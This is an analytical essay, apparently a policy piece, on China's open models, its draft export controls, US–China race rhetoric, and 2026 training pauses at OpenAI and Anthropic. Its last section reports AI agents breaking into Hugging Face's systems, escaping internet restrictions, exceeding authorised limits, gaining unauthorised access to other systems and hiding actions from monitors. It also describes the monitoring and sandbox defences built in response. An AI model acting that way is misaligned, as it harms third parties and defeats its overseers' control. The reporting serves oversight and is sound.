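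Part of that idea appeared in a draft regulation on 16 October. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese runs so far;
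- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

Press accounts differ on whether the model must also have been trained on data that Beijing considers important to national security or the economy. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are above the size limit, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

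The draft restricts open models much less than those limits suggest. It exempts anything already public. The ministry told journalists it promised automatic licences for new open releases, which in most cases would let a company go ahead as soon as it had filed (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases (Lianhe Zaobao, *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*). Public comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

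Even so, the draft would give officials a regular chance, which they have lacked, to examine a powerful model before it leaves the country. They could start refusing some releases without writing a new law. Their stated reasons also overlap with the pessimists' concern about weaker actors. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson warned of what might happen if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired AI that writes and modifies malicious code. The draft would ban the export of such technology above certain thresholds. It would also require a licence for some AI that finds software flaws, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin. Akin says the scope of the controls remains unsettled. Officials could keep a Chinese equivalent of Mythos closed if they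 applied these provisions to a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills.

### What Washington can restrict

The American government has little control over weights that someone else has published. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, covered only the weights of closed models. Cheung and Wang conclude that the government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

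Officials have therefore concentrated on American users. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off unlicensed Americans from their technology. By July 2026 officials were weighing milder measures, such as security warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of an Axios report. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. In November officials were discussing whether to make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites, and the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure.

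The chairmen's report also concluded that the United States lacks open models that can compete with China's on price and performance. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). There seems to be demand for American open models. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super drew 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models of that size.

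These policies may reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, and they could protect government systems from faults hidden in a model. They do almost nothing to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because a criminal using Kimi K3 would ignore a disclosure rule. Support for American open models could even make the spread worse. An American release stronger than the best Chinese model, which is presumably what Congress hopes for, would give everyone a capability that was previously closed, while a release that was no stronger would add little to what people can already download. Policies that help the US compete with China can therefore conflict with efforts to keep dangerous models out of circulation.

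### Using the months before open models catch up

Even if nobody can prevent an eventual open release, the time before it is still valuable. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to organisations it trusted, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software, and later offered the public a less capable version. Defenders with access gained a head start in April over anyone who relies on open models, and by early December it had lasted more than seven months.

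A head start helps defenders against hacking because the flaws they fix stay fixed. If they find most of the flaws that a Mythos-level model can find, and people install the patches, an open model at that level will be much less useful to attackers when it arrives. Installing the patches will probably be the slow part, since hospitals and water companies often run old systems that they can't easily take offline. A seven-month head start may be long enough to patch a browser but far too short to patch a power grid.

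Biological weapons are a harder case because the human body can't be patched the way software can, and new vaccines and stockpiles may take years. Webster suggests that developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and leave dangerous information out of its training data. Users who download the model can remove its refusals, but restoring missing knowledge is harder because someone has to find it and train it back in. The Chinese researcher Huang Li would go further and bar developers from publishing any model that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

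Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces some unexpected danger, American developers will probably encounter it first, which would give Beijing time to block the next open release or require changes to it. This is a sensible way to use China's lag, but it works only if American companies reveal what went wrong, the danger becomes apparent within about six months, and Chinese developers don't catch up.

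### If the closed developers paused

Suppose every developer of closed frontier models stopped training tomorrow, while Chinese companies carried on and published each new model as soon as they finished it. Without a pause, the public would get today's frontier capability in about six months if open models remain six months behind. With a pause, the date depends on how much the Chinese companies rely on copying. If they get most of their progress from the leader, as Gan assumes, the date would move to about twelve months from now. If they learn nothing from the leader, the pause would not change the date.

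So a pause would not hasten the day when anyone can download a model as good as today's best. It might delay that day, but it could not do so for long, and to that extent people are right to object that open models would make a pause futile.

The objection is weaker for capabilities that no model has yet. If closed developers keep going, they might reach a dangerous new level in a year, and an open model might follow six months later. If they pause for a year first, both models would arrive later, unless Chinese developers can advance the frontier on their own at close to the American pace. They probably can't yet, because they have a fraction of the computing power. A pause by closed developers would therefore delay public access to future capabilities even if no open developer joined it.

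If the companies building closed models paused, defenders would lose some of their advantage every month, because it comes from having better models than attackers can download. The companies could make up for this by giving defenders generous access to the best existing models, so that they could fix the flaws those models can find before open models could find them too.

Slowing down would also cost companies that sell closed models more than it would if there were no open models. Their customers can already choose Chinese models that, by one estimate in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, offer about 90 percent of the capability at a fraction of the price. As the gap narrowed, fewer customers would pay extra for a closed model, so the companies would start losing revenue well before a Chinese model caught up.

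What happened next would depend on whether the Chinese companies kept publishing their models. They would have less to gain from publishing once they had caught up with the Americans, and Beijing would have more reason to use its new licensing powers because it could no longer let others encounter the dangers first. A pause long enough for China to catch up might therefore end the period of open frontier models, though nobody can be confident of that.

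An agreement to halt AI development could stop the next large training run, but it could not remove models that people had already downloaded or stop those people from modifying them. Each release therefore sets a minimum level of available capability that no treaty can lower. The date of a halt matters for MIRI's plan partly because it determines how dangerous the best open model is by then.

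## Did DeepSeek harden the US–China race framing?

A halt that covers everyone would need the agreement of Washington and Beijing, and governments rarely agree to stop a contest they think they must win. Many politicians describe AI development as such a contest, a race between the United States and China with a single winner. American politicians had been talking about a race for years before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and some of the most important policies based on the idea were already in force or in preparation. The release mostly changed how far ahead people in Washington thought the United States was.

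### Race talk before R1

Eighteen months before DeepSeek released R1, the head of an AI company known for its caution was already citing foreign rivals as a reason not to pause. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators that AI posed grave threats to national security within two or three years, but that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". A month earlier Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, had warned that China's rulers might overtake the United States and write "the rules of the game". The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes both men and many others in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

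The government had also acted on the idea, introducing its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. In November 2024 the USCC, the congressional commission on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It did so even though the United States seemed comfortably ahead at the time, with four companies at the frontier, none of them Chinese (Goldstein and Salib, 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*). On 15 January 2025, five days before R1 came out, President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI.

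### What R1 changed

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Donald Trump returned to office. Trump quickly revoked Biden's order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous", and on 23 January he ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Investors panicked on 27 January, when Nvidia suffered what 80,000 Hours calls the biggest one-day loss in American stock market history. Trump's order came before the panic, so it can't have been a response to it, and his staff probably didn't conceive and draft the order in the three days after R1's release.

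The panic affected how people talked. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, and Trump called it a "wake-up call". Amodei argued in an essay that R1 was roughly what to expect from steady progress, but according to Goldstein and Salib, he still cited it as a reason to further restrict China's access to chips. He had been warning about rival powers since 2023, so R1 was a timely example for a view he already held.

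On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and warned European allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes. In March, American companies sent the government their proposals for the Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Even Anthropic urged officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment. The White House published the plan in July under the title *Winning the Race*.

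OpenAI's tone had hardened. In December 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke only of "our adversaries", but in a submission three months later the company named the Chinese Communist Party and gave a date. By then OpenAI was also asking for relief from regulation, and the threat from China supported its case. The submission is therefore stronger evidence that companies found the race framing useful than that R1 had alarmed them.

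The clearest change was that people began to describe the US lead as much shorter. In 2022 some experts had put it at three years or more. After R1, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". With a three-year lead, a politician could have argued that the country had time for careful rules, but that argument became much harder to make once people were measuring the lead in months.

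The shock has also outlasted the evidence behind it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and she infers from American policy that the unspoken answer is "the larger, the better". When tests show Chinese models months behind, people point instead to China's advantages in engineers, data or electricity. She thinks few of these would matter during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it can't use that power for AI without the chips it lacks. Qian's account rests partly on private conversations, so it is hard to check. If she is right, a larger measured lead would do little to make Washington willing to slow down.

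### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's language was harshest in September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The next day, in Ireland, Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). A day later he called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy". In a phone call to Jensen Huang, broadcast to a conference audience, he called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and suggested that China might be among those spreading it. Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping.

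By November he sounded more flexible. His party had just lost both houses of Congress, and in a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November he said he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them. He added that China had no guardrails and that he would not accept rules that put America in "a deep second position", according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

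Trump was wrong about China, whose 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, China's internet regulator has recently called for safety testing and for protection against losing control of AI. The same article notes that no American federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. It adds that the Chinese system may be weaker than it looks because several agencies share the work and some lack the technical skill to do it. A critic could fairly argue that China controls chatbot output more effectively than it controls dangerous capabilities, but Trump made a different claim.

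His November position allows safety rules that slow development only a little. In September he had treated almost any call for restraint as helping China. He changed his position days after an election defeat, and no new measurement of China's lag explains the change, so domestic politics probably influenced it more than anything DeepSeek had done.

### How Beijing describes the contest

Chinese leaders were also using competitive language long before R1. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025, three months after R1, he told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic technology", urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The official headline was a call for China to rely on itself and concentrate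 on applying AI. Abiri quotes both speeches and also cites the computer scientist Gao Wen, who wrote in the party's newspaper in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. R1 doesn't seem to have changed this language much.

China's stress on self-reliance and applications helps to explain why its government reportedly left hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips sitting in Hong Kong. A government that wanted the best possible model next year would let its developers buy every Nvidia chip they could get. The decision makes more sense if the government cares more about having its own chip industry in ten years.

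When Chinese officials address other countries, they speak mostly about cooperation. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The next month, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance by one country, as DW reported. He also objected to the "overstretching" of national security, a familiar complaint about American export controls, according to Fortune (2026). China was offering 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centers shared with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular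 Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

These offers may be sincere, but they also suit a country that is behind in frontier AI. China would gain if nobody restricted chip sales and developing countries used Chinese systems. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the conference as a chance for Beijing to pitch a different model of global AI development, so the cooperative language is partly a way of competing.

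Beijing objected to containment in its response to Amodei's September essay, but it did not reject a slowdown as such in the remarks quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The essay called for a global slowdown that included China, but also for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips so that democracies would stay ahead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's computing power.

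On the day of the Global Times editorial, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay warning that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software flaws at scale and carry out complex attacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. American officials say much the same about China. Chen's fear gives Beijing a reason both to want limits on American models and to build its own.

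### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for many years, doubts the assumption in much American race rhetoric that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and argues that China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy. China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind America's in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government that expected superintelligence soon would find that plan absurd, because a two-year lag could mean total defeat. Alexander concludes that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, though he makes an exception for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

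The delayed chip shipments and Xi's emphasis on applications fit Alexander's account. But he infers beliefs from strategy, and the strategy has other possible explanations. Chinese leaders may take superintelligence seriously but have too few chips to race for it, or they may think it is further away than Americans do. Xi's July call for safeguards against losing control of AI suggests that he has at least heard the argument. As Abiri points out, the party debates policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from speeches and revised rules. OpenAI's phrase "overtake us by 2030" could describe a country that wants the world's biggest AI industry and has no particular interest in superintelligence.

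For the pessimists, whether Beijing is aiming for superintelligence may matter less than it seems, because a follower that copies whatever the leader builds could reach it a few months later without ever having aimed for it. The question matters more for diplomacy. If Beijing mainly wants useful applications, it could accept a ban on superintelligence without giving up much that it values, but if it secretly hopes to get there first, it would have a strong reason to cheat.

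### What the race argument has to assume

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk, and they would write the rules once the country is safely ahead. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating would last, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys.

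Abiri argues from the record up to R1 that a lead is unlikely to last. On Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MATH, a standard mathematics test, it fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power and nearly twelve times as much private AI investment. Abiri explains that know-how spreads through open models, published research and people who change jobs, and that each level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reach. He concludes that if leads vanish within months, a country that gives up oversight takes on permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

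His percentages exaggerate how much of the lead disappeared, since Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models still trailed by seven months on average. A Chinese company matches each American advance after about half a year, but by then American companies have advanced further, so the United States has kept a short lead for years.

That helps Abiri's opponents less than they might hope. This kind of lead lasts only while the leader keeps racing, so the time to "tidy up later" never arrives. Strict rules would use up the lead whenever they were written, and the politicians who refused to give up a seven-month lead this year will probably face the same choice next year with another seven-month lead.

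The case for racing is strongest if takeoff is fast, because even a few months' lead might then be decisive. Abiri accepts that the trade might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits. But careless speed is also most dangerous in a fast takeoff, because there is the least time to correct mistakes.

### Race harder, or call it off?

R1 persuaded many Americans that their country had to race harder. In March 2025, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib drew the opposite lesson from it. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has ten miles to go, might reasonably run. But if both start level and can agree to cancel the race, cancelling is obviously better.

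The arithmetic is simple. Say that winning is worth W, losing costs L, and cancelling leaves everything as it is. A runner with probability p of winning does better by racing only if

pW > (1 − p)L

Racing makes sense for a country with a 95 percent chance of winning unless losing would be more than 19 times as bad as winning would be good. If its chance falls to 50 percent, racing makes sense only if the gain from winning would be larger than the harm from losing. Few people would accept even odds if losing meant permanent domination by a rival. So the closer China gets to the US, the more both countries should want a truce.

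Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", where each step ahead is worth more than the last. An AI 5 percent better than the rival's might bring a 5 percent advantage, while one 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. The side already ahead gains the most from another step, and evenly matched competitors gain the least. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory at the frontier, with an American and a Chinese chief executive, which would give both countries the strongest AI at about the same time. They cite New START, a treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear weapons, as a precedent for checking compliance, though they concede that its inspections have broken down.

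The weak point in Goldstein and Salib's argument is the option to cancel. The footrace runners can see whether the other has stopped, but a government can't easily tell whether its rival is training a model in secret. Without a way to check, a close race makes stopping alone more dangerous, because even a little cheating could decide it. Similarly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Goldstein and Salib give both countries a good reason to seek a verifiable deal, but no guidance on what to do until they have one.

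They also assume a tie that may never have existed. They note that OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger model than R1, a few weeks before DeepSeek's release. If the United States is still half a year ahead with many times more computing power, it may think its chance of winning is well above 50 percent. By the same arithmetic, that makes racing more attractive. An American official who believed this could still prefer a deal because both countries might lose if the winner lost control of its AI, an outcome the footrace leaves out.

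### How much speed do safety rules cost?

Alexander accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks whether safety rules could make the US lose it. He looks at bills lawmakers were discussing, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, report alarming results and protect whistleblowers. He estimates that the tests would cost about $25 million, while training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for measures campaigners would ask for next, such as outside audits.

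Alexander thinks tenfold more computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, then the delay from a rule that raises training costs by a fraction r is

delay = (12 to 24 months) × log₁₀(1 + r)

A 2 percent increase shortens the American lead by three to six days. By the same formula, cutting the American advantage in computing power from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that large-scale chip exports to China could cut the computing advantage to about twofold. He argues that anyone who really feared losing the race would worry far more about selling chips than about safety rules. Yet Sacks opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the limits on chip sales.

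He adds that some safety rules might even help. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. A rule that prevented one theft of a frontier model could easily save more than six days.

The best reply is that Alexander's estimate covers only mild rules. He accepts that his figure could be ten times too low and that there could be ten such rules. If each of ten rules added 10 percent to costs, the formula would give a delay of five to ten months, roughly the whole measured lead. A rule that makes a company wait for approval could also delay it by weeks while adding almost nothing to its costs. By autumn 2026 Amodei and others were asking for a deliberate slowdown, which would delay companies far more than a requirement to publish a safety policy. Alexander notes that most advocates of a pause want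 both countries to join it, and he agrees that fear of China will be a relevant objection if rules ever slow American developers substantially.

The argument for stricter rules has to rest on how China would respond. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports one version of it, that regulating American companies would slow China too because Chinese progress depends closely on American progress. Like a pause, regulation would slow only the part of China's progress that comes from copying.

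### Which decisions did the race argument change?

A politician who mentions China in a speech about a policy may have wanted that policy anyway. Evidence that the race influenced a decision is stronger when officials cited the race in the decision itself, or when the decision makes little sense without it.

| Decision | Timing | Did the race argument change it? |
|---|---|---|
| First broad AI chip export controls, October 2022 | Two years before R1 | Yes. The controls exist to hold China back |
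| Trump's replacement of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | The week of R1's release, before the market fall | Probably in part. The new order makes American dominance its aim |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, May 2025 | After R1 | It helped to win a vote in the House, but the ban never became law |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | After R1, though Trump ordered it before the market fall | Yes, in its stated aims. R1's own effect is unclear |
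| Order to challenge state AI laws in court, December 2025 | After R1 | Possibly. Companies also had commercial reasons to want it |
| Permission to sell H20 and H200 chips to China, July 2025 and January 2026 | After R1 | If so, not in the usual direction. These decisions helped Chinese developers |

The attempted ban on state AI laws is the clearest case of the Regulation Sacrifice. The ban's supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it, and in May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where he promised to outrace China instead of imposing "European-style regulations". After the ban failed in Congress, Trump pursued a similar aim through a December order, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour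 l'IA*).

In early February 2025, about a week after the market fall, Google also dropped a 2018 pledge not to use its AI for weapons, and its leaders wrote that democracies should lead in AI. The timing fits a reaction to DeepSeek, but Google stood to gain military contracts too, and it is hard to separate the two motives.

China may have made a similar trade in 2023, when it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, along with a demand that chatbots' answers always be accurate. Reuters judged the final version far less onerous. Abiri cites scholars who think Beijing wanted to give its companies an edge, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial.

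None of these decisions clearly depended on R1. DeepSeek clearly did lead to others, such as the removal of its products from American government systems, but those did not trade safety for speed. Trump's administration invoked China when it wanted fewer rules for American developers, then let China buy the chips that Chinese developers most needed. Those chip sales are the strongest reason to doubt that fear of losing drove American policy as a whole.

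## Has any leading developer slowed down while rivals were close?

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. AI companies can do this without the US government's permission, but the pessimists' account of competition implies that a company with rivals close behind will keep going. Whether these pauses are evidence against that account depends on what the companies stopped, why they stopped it and how much of their lead they gave up.

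### A promise tied to the competition

The pessimists' best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer with the strongest reputation for caution. In 2023 it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this promise back to the company in a letter in August 2026, along with similar promises by OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

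By then Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise. It rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic itself decides whether a lead is significant. At most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted this condition, no more than one would have to pause at any time, and none would have to if the leaders were level.

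In June, Anthropic made another conditional offer, saying it would slow down if every other developer did the same. The software blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" in *Same Song, New Ticker*. In August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

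Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause and made what remained of it depend on its competitors, much as pessimists would expect. But it could still choose to pause without the promise, and it later did more than its policy required.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In some of the 2026 stoppages, companies paused to fix a problem that made it unsafe to continue. In others, the company withheld a finished or nearly finished model but may have kept training its successors. Deliberately slowing down before anything has gone wrong is the best test of whether a leader will use its lead for safety.

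| Developer | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | Reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of Mythos | Its hacking ability | Withheld release |
| OpenAI | Two weeks in July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's hacking ability | Repair |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Repair, extended as a precaution |
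| OpenAI | 7 August to 3 September | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Astra's hacking ability | Withheld release |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, by 31 August | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Followed unauthorised access during tests | Probably repair |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got round its internet restrictions | Repair |
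| OpenAI | Planned for October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It overstepped its authorised limits in tests | Withheld release |
| Anthropic | November to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | Deliberate cut in pace |

OpenAI's summer pause began after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold. The hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, so the hold can't have lasted much more than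 five and a half weeks.

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI used the time for safety work. It isolated its training systems more strictly from the internet and from each other, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

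The new monitoring may delay OpenAI more than the pause did. It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. By Scott Alexander's formula, making all training 20 percent more expensive would shorten a lead by one to two months. OpenAI should lose less time than that because the monitoring covers only part of its work, but the monitoring is continuing after the two-week pause.

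Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra, was not involved in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI kept this promise, at least in part, even though slowing down was expensive.

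Self-interest may also have played a part. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would leave without a pause. A reckless company can lose researchers to its rivals, though pessimists focus mainly on the customers and investors a cautious company might lose.

The second pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) connected the decision to a different disclosure, about agents that had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the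 summer. The dates support the first account. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October and said the pause had lasted 11 days, so it must have begun on 20 September, the day of the training incident.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and some routes to the internet, which the company says it fixed before resuming. Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier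 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic took a similar step over the summer, announcing on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had earlier gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in which they were mistakenly given internet access.

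On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

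Along with the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale capability research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it. He says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

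### How much of a lead did they spend?

If the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, the American lead is about 28 weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause was 7 percent of that lead, its 11-day pause was 6 percent, and Anthropic's six weeks were 21 percent. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped, and six weeks is about a ninth of that. These figures are upper limits on how much of their lead the companies gave up, because each continued part of its research.

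The same six weeks would be a much larger share of a lead over American rivals. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, it would be giving up nearly half its lead. A company that slows down alone therefore risks being overtaken by another American company long before a Chinese one overtakes it. A rule that bound all American developers would remove most of that risk.

Anthropic's longest delay was with Mythos, which it held back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his November essay as saying that such decisions had lost Anthropic substantial parts of its commercial lead. Anthropic gave up sales and publicity, but there is no sign that it gave up four months of research.

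The pauses do not seem to have pushed OpenAI off the frontier straight away. It released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest reinforcement learning run. Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release is weak evidence of how much the pauses set OpenAI back, though, because the run it held back longest was for later versions of Astra.

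OpenAI has since said that the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after that pause began, and by November Ahmed was using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for comparison with the best Chinese model. If OpenAI lost ground, it probably lost it to Anthropic. The measured Chinese lag in December was about the same as its average for 2023 to 2025, so there is no good evidence that Chinese developers gained on either company because of the pauses.

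It is too early to judge Anthropic's delay. In *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of its article, UA.News cites an estimate that the effects may appear in the second half of 2027 if the delay runs past January. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

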